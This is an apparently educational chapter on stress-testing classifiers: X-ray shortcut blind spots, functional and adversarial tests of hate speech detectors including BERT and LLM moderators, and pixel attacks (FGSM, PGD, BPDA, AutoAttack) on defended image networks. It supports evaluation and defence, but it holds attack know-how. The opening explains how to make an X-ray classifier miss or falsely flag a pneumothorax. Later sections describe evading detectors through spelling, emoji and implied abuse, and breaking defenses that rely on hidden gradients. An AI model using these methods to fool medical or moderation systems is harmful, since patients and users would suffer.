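A correct description of a classifier's blind spot would help an attacker as much as a developer. Someone who wanted the classifier to miss a pneumothorax could submit an X-ray taken before the drain was inserted, or erase the drain from a later one. They could also cause a false alarm by painting a drain into a healthy patient's X-ray. None of these methods requires knowing how the classifier works internally.

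Kina and Petersen's figure of 0.23 suggests how badly a classifier can do when the drain is always misleading, although their test used real X-rays and a training set that exaggerated the shortcut. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an experiment with edited images, in which adding surgical skin markings to pictures of skin lesions could reverse a classifier's prediction.

Keeping the description secret would offer little protection. Domino needs only a classifier's outputs, so an outsider who can submit labeled images could run the same search as the developer. An attacker without that access could train a substitute on public X-rays and look for weaknesses in it. Classifiers trained on two public collections both relied on drains, so the original classifier might well share a weakness found in the substitute.

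## Hate speech detectors tested one ability at a time

The auditors of the X-ray classifiers started with errors and looked for what the errors had in common, by eye or with slice discovery. Testers can instead start with a suspected weakness and write inputs that isolate it. This is easier with text than with X-rays, which require a patient, because anyone can write a new message in seconds.

Researchers have often tested one ability at a time in hate speech detectors, programs that help websites decide which posts to remove or send to a moderator. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic one, or at people because they belong to it.

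### Functional tests and minimal pairs

A functional test is a set of short inputs with known answers that all check the same ability. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought it to language programs with a method and a software tool called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as coping with negation or typing errors, and tries to write three types of test for each:

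- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. A program that detects the mood of a review should not treat "The food is not poor" as a complaint.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the name of a city, and checks that the output stays the same.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make its mood look more positive.

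The last two types compare outputs before and after a change, so they also work on unlabeled messages. Testers produce many cases quickly by writing templates with gaps and filling them from word lists. A template filled from lists of ten negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns gives 2,000 sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". All three got at least 90% of them wrong. A research model based on BERT, an open language model, got 85% wrong, although it had correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in an ordinary set of film reviews. Presumably most of those sentences held other clues to the reviewer's opinion.

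A minimal pair is two inputs that differ as little as possible but belong to different classes, so a detector can only get both right by responding to the difference. The table below uses an invented protected group, the Islanders, and an invented slur for them, "mudfoot". The example detector is a crude rule that flags any message containing "awful" or "mudfoot".

| Ability | Message | True class | Result of the keyword rule |
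|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | "Islanders are awful." | Hateful | Correct |
| Negation | "Islanders are not awful." | Harmless | False alarm |
| Quoted abuse | "It's cruel to say 'Islanders are awful'." | Harmless | False alarm |
| Slur | "Typical mudfoot." | Hateful | Correct |
| Reclaimed slur | "Proud mudfoot, born and raised." | Harmless | False alarm |
| Altered spelling | "Islanders are awfu1." | Hateful | Miss |
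| Implied insult | "I count my change when an Islander serves me." | Hateful | Miss |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride. A word-list rule flags some harmless messages and misses some hateful ones because it responds to words regardless of how they are used. A longer list would catch more of the hateful messages but also add more false alarms.

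### How HateCheck chose and checked its cases

Röttger and colleagues applied this method to hate speech. They first drew 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems penalize people who quote abuse to criticize it, so the researchers included a test for quoted abuse.

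The researchers dropped abilities that depend on context outside the message, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as jokes. That left 29 abilities, 18 tested with hateful cases and 11 with harmless ones. They wrote each harmless case to contrast with a hateful one while changing as little as possible.

The researchers generated most of the 3,901 original cases by filling 460 templates with slurs or the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then labeled each case, and their labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers removed the 22 cases where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728. Without this check, a detector could be marked wrong because a case was badly written.

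### One function failed almost completely

Röttger and colleagues ran HateCheck on four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT models they had trained on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly on six of the 29 functions.

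| Function | Cases | True class | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred | 140 | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Slur used as abuse | 144 | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate | 133 | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Abuse quoted to condemn it | 173 | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
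| Spaces added between letters | 173 | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All 29 functions | 3,728 | Both | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective had the best overall score, yet it got only 5 of the 133 harmless negated cases right. Those 128 errors lowered its overall accuracy by just 3.4 percentage points. HateCheck also has a function for sentences that negation makes hateful, such as a statement that a group's lives do not matter. Perspective flagged 96.4% of those hateful cases and 96.2% of the harmless negated ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

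SiftNinja's 96.2% on negated hate is weak evidence that it handles negation, because it let through most messages, hateful and non-hateful, and caught only 9% of the hateful ones. A detector's score on either kind of message therefore means little without its score on the other.

Breaking the results down further showed that the first BERT model's errors varied with the slur used and the group named. The model correctly labelled all 15 reclaimed uses of one slur as non-hateful but wrongly flagged all 32 reclaimed uses of two others. On templates that differed only in the group they named, its accuracy was 35% for women and between 69% and 74% for the other six groups. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) on the held-out part of its own training collection had been 70.8, close to the second model's 70.3, and did not reveal these differences.

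The overall figures in the table depend on HateCheck's mix of cases, more than two thirds of which are hateful, so they are not estimates of accuracy on a real website.

### What a pass is worth

Failing a functional test shows that a detector has a weakness. The main limit of these tests is that passing shows only that the detector handled the listed cases. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this and describe broad claims based on good HateCheck scores as a misuse. They offer the suite as a diagnostic tool to use alongside tests on real posts. When the commercial mood detectors treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

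This limit does little harm when developers use HateCheck to diagnose a detector's failures, because a developer who learns that a detector fails on negation knows what kind of training data to add. The limit becomes serious if developers use a good score to promote a detector, because HateCheck's cases are public and a developer could train on them directly.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds faults that other testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the mood detectors. The team already had its own tests for negation, and customers had been reporting problems for years, but the session still revealed many new faults.

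In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant faults. Those given a list of abilities to consider found 5.5, and those given both the list and templates found 6.2. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the list.

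### Writing against the current model

A fixed test suite covers only the weaknesses its designers anticipated. In dynamic data collection, people write inputs to fool the current model, developers retrain it on those inputs, and the writers then try to fool the new version.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators try to fool a hate speech detector over four rounds. The first model was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Each round added about 10,000 entries, and a website showed the annotators whether the model had misclassified what they typed.

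| Round | What the annotators worked from | Entries that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 54.7% |
| 2 | A list of known weaknesses | 34.3% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts, substantially altered | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with an assigned target group | 27.7% |

These rates are an imperfect measure of the model's progress. The annotators became more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement. But from round 2 onwards, half the entries were minimal edits that turned a hateful message into a harmless one or the reverse. The annotators wrote these edits without seeing the model's answers, which may have made the later entries less effective at fooling it.

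Fixed test sets give a better comparison. On held-out entries from round 4, the first model had a macro F1 of 61 and the last model had 76. The last model scored 92 on entries from round 1, so the round 4 entries were much harder to classify. In the rounds where annotators recorded the type of abuse, threats fooled the models 18% of the time, and subtle or implied abuse fooled them 46% of the time.

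Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%, but Vidgen and colleagues warn that the suite was not a fully independent test, because the list of weaknesses in round 2 resembled HateCheck's functions. Retraining after the first round also made the model worse on HateCheck's harmless cases, which later rounds had to correct.

A model that passes one set of tests can still fail on inputs those tests don't cover. In a follow-up project, *Hatemoji* (2021), annotators attacked a model trained on all four rounds by using emoji, which it had rarely seen in training. Its F1 was 0.85 on the text from the earlier rounds and 0.49 on the new messages. Once this gap had been found, retraining models on emoji closed it and only lowered F1 on the text to 0.84.

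Finding such gaps takes time and money. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour over four months and needed a website that could run the current model quickly. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a shared web platform for collecting data this way, so teams don't have to build their own.

### Errors made with high confidence

A high-confidence error is a wrong answer that the classifier gives with a score far from the threshold. Uncertain answers can go to a human moderator, but confident ones often take effect without review. Ordinary quality checks rarely find high-confidence errors, because random samples contain few errors of any kind and reviewers who want more errors usually look at the uncertain cases.

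Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, calculated how slowly random checking would find the errors of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, reviewers must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed. They would also see about 1,000 false alarms.

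The researchers therefore paid online workers to find pages that would fool the classifier. At first, they offered the same bonus for any error, and workers mostly sent harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since those were easier to find. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task. They also tied the bonus, up to 50 cents, to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

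In the final version, the hate speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. The gap overstates the workers' success rate, because they saw the classifier's answer first and could discard pages that it got right. More importantly, about a quarter of the errors the workers found were objectionable pages that the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, while the errors in the sample were mostly near the threshold.

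Not every confident error points to a blind spot. A classifier that reports 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, judge a search by the ratio

errors found / Σ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the classifier's confidence in its answer to the i-th input checked. If a search picks 200 inputs with 95% confidence, chance alone should produce 10 errors. Finding 30 gives a ratio of 3, which suggests that the search has reached a region where the classifier is overconfident.

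### Language models as test writers

CheckList made limited use of a language model, to suggest words for the gaps in templates. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) used one more extensively in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They showed GPT-3.5 a high-confidence error and asked it to explain what might have caused the error. They then asked for a different possible weakness on the same topic, and for new labeled examples to fit each explanation. People did the same tasks for comparison.

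Retraining on the model's examples cut high-confidence errors by 22% on average, compared with 16% for the examples people wrote, and the model cost less than a tenth as much. People did better on some tasks, particularly familiar ones.

The experiments used film reviews, paraphrases and question answering, so they don't show how well the method would work on hate speech. A few wrong labels are tolerable in training data, but a test suite written by a language model would need the same human checking that HateCheck's cases received. The explanations also need checking, because a drop in errors does not prove that any particular explanation was right.

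### Commercial services and their successors

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. Their datasets included ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written statements that imply abuse without using slurs, and HateXplain, which contains short posts written by people in more explicit language.

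| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

Every service missed more hate in ToxiGen and flagged more harmless posts in HateXplain, as the keyword rule for the Islanders would. One of OpenAI's reported figures for ToxiGen is doubtful, because 70% accuracy on a dataset with equal classes would mean that it missed about 54% of the hate, not 33%.

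Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective's area under the ROC curve on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate with moderately more false alarms. Google's score on HateXplain was 0.52, close to guessing, so no threshold would make it accurate.

The researchers tested the keyword explanation directly by swapping the names of minority groups for those of majority groups in otherwise identical sentences, which is an invariance test in CheckList's terms. Most minority names raised the score, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data may well be the cause, since 85% of the HateXplain sentences that contained the neutral group names used in this test were labeled hate speech. In ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

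The researchers also sorted about 2,000 errors by hand. Implied hate accounted for between 19% and 28% of each service's misses, and altered spelling for at most 3%. They take this as a sign that the services handle altered spelling better than implied hate. But the share also depends on how many misspelled messages the datasets contain, so only a functional test would show whether this is true.

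Results like these go out of date, sometimes without warning. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, because Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a version history. Perspective's HateCheck results therefore describe the service as it was in December 2020, and nobody will be able to repeat the test after Jigsaw closes the service at the end of 2026.

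Many platforms are turning to language models that can be given a moderation policy in plain language. Their results on HateCheck are mixed. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gave three open models various definitions of hate speech and averaged the errors. Llama 3 missed 5% of hateful slurs and wrongly flagged 37% of negated hate, far below Perspective's 96% in 2020. But it also wrongly flagged 71% of reclaimed slurs and 94% of cases that quoted abuse to condemn it, which is no real improvement on Perspective.

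Performance also varies between languages, and the tests cannot always be translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. In the Tamil part of *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a suite for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini caught 93% of implied insults, OpenAI's o3 caught 79% and DeepSeek 29%. Scores on slurs ranged from 0% to 100%, but nearly all of them are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight test cases.

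*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how four moderation systems and four general language models handle reclaimed slurs in English, using 300 real and constructed posts. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was built specifically for moderation made little difference.

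The comparison somewhat favored the human annotators. They answered on the assumption that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Two of the moderation systems could only label a post unsafe or harmful, which the researchers counted as judging the slur derogatory. Most of the systems were from 2024, so stronger models might do better.

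Chance and Chang then added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This could only affect systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed those systems' explanations more than their decisions.

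## Image classifiers attacked with small pixel changes

An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier can calculate which pixel changes will fool it, whereas someone testing a hate speech detector has to guess which change of wording will work. The pixel changes can be too small for a person to notice and still make an ordinary classifier wrong on practically every image. Over the past decade, researchers have published hundreds of classifiers designed to resist these attacks, and other researchers have attacked many of them again, so this field has an unusually good record of how well claims of robustness hold up.

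### CIFAR-10 and the limit of 8/255

Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Developers train classifiers on 50,000 of the photographs and test them on the other 10,000. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers per photograph.

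In the standard test, the attacker may raise or lower every one of these numbers by at most 8. Researchers write the limit as 8/255 because they usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The set of allowed changes, which the definition of worst-case risk called A(x), is then

A(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i }.

Limiting the size of the pixel changes keeps the subject of the picture recognizable, so the true class stays the same. The requirement that altered malware must still run has the same purpose. Real attackers have no reason to respect the exact limit, but it lets everyone test against the same rule. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

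### Following the gradient

A loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer gives an attacker no hint of whether a change is bringing the classifier closer to a mistake. Attackers therefore use a smooth loss L, which rises steadily as the classifier's confidence in the true class falls. The gradient g of this loss lists, for each of the 3,072 inputs, how fast the loss rises as that input rises. For a small change δ,

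L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, where ε is the limit, and each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. So the attacker moves every value by the full amount, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one gradient calculation. If a pixel value ends up below 0 or above 255, the attacker clips it to the nearest valid value.

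Suppose a classifier for images of two gray pixels, a and b, calculates the score 3a − 2b and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An image with a = 100 and b = 135 scores 300 − 270 = 30, so the label is "cat". An attacker can lower the score by reducing a by 8 and raising b by 8. The new image, with a = 92 and b = 143, scores 276 − 286 = −10, so the label changes to "dog". Changing each pixel by only 8 lowers the score by 8 × (3 + 2) = 40.

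The effects of small pixel changes add up as the number of pixels grows. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and every weight is 2.5 or −2.5. An attack that changes each input by 8 in the direction that hurts the classifier would move the score by 8 × 2.5 × 3,072, or 61,440. Random changes of 8 up or down would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 8 × 2.5 × √3,072, or about 1,100. The attack moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size, which is why a classifier can handle grainy pictures well and still fail badly under attack.

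*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small pixel changes because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

For a linear classifier, one step finds the worst allowed change. A neural network's gradient varies from one image to the next, so a single large step can overshoot. The loss might rise over the first three levels of change, for example, and fall after that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the update as

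xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ].

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back to the limit. In most of its experiments, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used steps of 0.15ε, which is 1.2 levels when the limit is 8, and took 20 steps if the attacker had a copy of the classifier. A value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the seventh. The remaining steps let the attack change direction wherever the sign of the gradient has changed.

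### Training on attacked images

The main defense is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes it as a problem with two opposing parts. If θ stands for the network's weights, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The expression inside the outer minimum is the worst-case risk with a smooth loss. In practice, the developer takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on them against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. The developer then attacks the next batch using the adjusted network. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

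Developers used the same idea when they retrained hate speech detectors on messages written to fool them, but here a program creates the attacks and can alter every image in every batch.

Adversarial training has held up well under later attacks. The network from the 2017 paper still classifies 44.04% of attacked images correctly on RobustBench. The best entry from 2020 gets 65.87%, the best from 2023 71.07%, and the best from 2024 73.71%. The later networks are larger and were trained on many more images.

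In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 2024 network using 300 million synthetic images. They also worked out how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of training data. They still call the problem unsolved, since the best undefended classifiers are close to 100% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

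### Why early results were too good

Many other defenses looked strong when their developers tested them but failed soon afterwards. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Sometimes the developers had used a weak attack with only one or a few steps. Gradient masking is a harder problem to notice, because the defense hides the gradient from the attacker but leaves the classifier's weak points in place.

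Suppose the developer of the two-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 4. A tiny change to a pixel now usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. The developer would record perfect robustness. But the earlier attacked image, whose pixel values of 92 and 143 round to 92 and 144, scores −12, so the classifier still answers "dog".

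The attacker can find this image just by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient and putting it back when checking the result. This is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker replaces any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute, but only for the gradient calculation.

Defenses that add random noise cause a related problem, because the gradient differs each time the classifier runs. An attacker can average the gradient over several runs, and a tester who doesn't do this will probably overstate the defense's robustness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes recent work on diffusion purification, a defense that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. The defense's apparent robustness collapsed once testers calculated the gradients and sampled the randomness correctly.

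Two rounds of retesting made these problems widely known. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many new defenses depended on hidden gradients. Talluri says the three researchers broke seven defenses from one leading conference, while Carlini and colleagues say eight. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses. Carlini and colleagues say that by 2025, researchers generally no longer considered breaking a single defense worth publishing.

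Also in 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. Talluri reports that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The errors could be large. A network from a 2020 conference paper, still listed at the bottom of the RobustBench table, classifies 93.79% of ordinary images correctly and 0.26% of attacked ones.

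Testing a defense only against attackers who do not know about it can still make it look stronger than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defenses on images of web-shop pages, which an AI agent might see while shopping for a user. Compressing each image as a JPEG file gave 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the compression, but only 8.3% against one who did and used BPDA. With added random noise instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The samples were small, but the uncertainty ranges before and after do not overlap.

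### Four attacks in one test

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is now the standard first test. It combines four attacks that fail in different circumstances. It has no settings for the tester to choose, so nobody can weaken it by accident.

| Attack | How it searches | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual cross-entropy loss | Most classifiers with usable gradients |
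| APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | Classifiers with extremely high confidence |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, then checks it against the limit | Images on which the other searches stall |
| Square Attack | Alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the classifier's outputs | Hidden or misleading gradients |

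Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Suppose a classifier's three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the true class at 5. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the classifier's answers stay the same, but the combined probability of the wrong classes falls to roughly e⁻²⁰⁰. A computer will usually round that to zero, and the gradient disappears with it. APGD-DLR avoids this by using the ratio

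−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the true class and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores of all. The ratio is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right after all four attacks, since one success is all an attacker needs. If xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the version of image i that attack k produces, then

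robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ 1[ f(xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) = yᵢ ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong.

AutoAttack is the same for every classifier, so it is not an adaptive attack. RobustBench therefore also lists the best-known robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has achieved, and flags entries on which AutoAttack may be unreliable. For most entries, the best-known robust accuracy is equal or nearly equal to the accuracy under AutoAttack. The three entries below are exceptions, and each adds something to an adversarially trained network.

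| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the best 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Under AutoAttack alone, each addition appeared to raise robust accuracy by one to five points. Under stronger attacks, all three modified networks had lower robust accuracy than the networks they were built from. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals, like the rounding in the two-pixel example, and the testers lowered its scores with an attack that used BPDA. For the neural ODE entry, they also attacked the original network and tested the modified one on the resulting images.

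Stronger general-purpose attacks exist too. Talluri mentions one that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Upper and lower bounds

An attack can miss errors, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. As attacks improve, each score on the leaderboard can only stay the same or fall.

Certified methods give a lower bound, because they prove that no allowed change to an image can alter the answer. For the two-pixel classifier, simple arithmetic shows that no change within the limit can move the score by more than 40. The answer is therefore certain to stay "cat" for any image that scores more than 40, but the proof doesn't cover the image that scored 30.

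Neural networks are harder to certify as robust to small pixel changes. One method starts with the range of values each pixel could take, then calculates the range of each internal signal from the ranges of the signals that feed into it, and continues through to the final scores. If the true class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the method certifies the image. The ranges are usually too wide because the signals cannot all reach their extremes at once, so the method fails to certify some robust images.

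For one network on RobustBench, robust accuracy has both a proven lower bound and an upper bound from attacks. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and they proved that 32.24% of its answers on the test images were correct and robust. AutoAttack left 32.64% correct. The true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, which differ by 40 images in 10,000. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which is too low for most purposes. The leading networks have far higher accuracy under attack, but there is no proof that their true robust accuracy is that high.

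Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. Instead of classifying an image once, it makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image makes little difference to the cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, then no change shorter than

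R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

That isn't enough for the CIFAR-10 limit, because a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a length of (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74. Covering that length with the same 99% of votes would require a σ of about 0.75, which is three quarters of the full range from darkest to brightest. Few classifiers could recognize anything through so much noise. Smoothing is therefore better suited to limits on the total length of a change than to limits on each pixel.

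The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to the network alone. Since p comes from a finite number of votes, the system has to use a cautious estimate, and a small chance remains that the certificate is wrong. Programming errors can also cause certificates to fail. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

### Which network leads

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed all 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench tests at the 8/255 limit. It ranked them by AutoAttack results alone and found MeanSparse the most robust, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 75.28% on attacked images (robust accuracy). RobustBench instead ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy, which puts the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and MeanSparse second,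 with 73.10% robust accuracy. The RobustBench ranking is better because an attack designed for MeanSparse has shown that 75.28% is too high.

Bunzel also gives a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 networks. Averaging the leaderboard's AutoAttack column gives the same result, and using the best-known figures instead lowers the mean only to 53.2%. The mean is a poor guide to what is possible today because it includes early networks and several defenses that failed completely.

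The newest entries date from 2024, so a better network may exist that nobody has submitted. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust accuracy after replacing the last layer of the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The new layer compares each image's internal features with a typical example of each class and picks the nearest class. Each typical example is based partly on the network's first guesses about the other images in the same batch.

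These guesses can flip suddenly as an image changes, and Wang acknowledges that this hides gradients. An earlier design that relied entirely on the guesses had no real robustness. He therefore attacked two substitutes, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and then tested the resulting images on the real system. He also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

That is a much better test than most early defenses received, but the figure still needs an independent check. The original network scored 74.1% in Wang's tests, slightly above the leaderboard's 73.71%, so Wang's tests were probably a little weaker. The three additions in the earlier table had also seemed to improve robustness by a few points.

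Even a correct ranking covers only changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Talluri describes a study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Networks with adversarial training make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the 98 defended networks with the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which is 99.5% accurate. On average, the defended networks were 12.0 percentage points less accurate, and the ten most robust were 5.9 points less accurate.

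Part of that gap comes from the design of the networks rather than the defense. When Bunzel compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points. For the 41 networks with an exact match, it was 7.9 points. The gap is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it averaged 14.0 points for exact matches, and the average robust accuracy was only 32.1%.

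A gap of 5.8 points between the RobustBench leader and the best undefended classifier may sound modest, but it means an error rate of 6.3% instead of 0.5%, or more than twelve times as many mistakes. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of the images are under attack and an undefended classifier gets all of those wrong. The defended network then makes fewer errors overall only if

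93.68(1 − q) + 73.71q > 99.5(1 − q),

which requires q to be more than about 7.3%. Few services face attacks on one image in fourteen. An operator might still choose the defended network if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Some developers combine a defended network with an ordinary one to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. One such system on RobustBench has an accuracy of 95.23% on unaltered images, 1.6 points above the leader, and 68.06% on attacked images, 5.7 points below it.

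### Confusion matrices under attack

RobustBench gives a single robust accuracy for all ten classes. Like ordinary accuracy, this can hide large differences between classes. A tester can look for these differences by attacking every test image and building a confusion matrix, with the true class in the row and the classifier's prediction after the attack in the column. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images in each of three classes.

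| True class | Labeled cat | Labeled dog | Labeled truck | Correct before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 400 | 570 | 30 | 900 |
| Dog | 450 | 530 | 20 | 910 |
| Truck | 40 | 30 | 930 | 990 |

The attack lowers accuracy from 93% to 62%. Robust accuracy by class, which is the diagonal entry divided by the row total, is 40% for cats, 53% for dogs and 93% for trucks. Before the attack, accuracy differed by at most 9 points between classes. An attacker can usually make the classifier misread a picture of a cat but not a picture of a truck, so the overall figure of 62% is a poor estimate of robust accuracy for either class.

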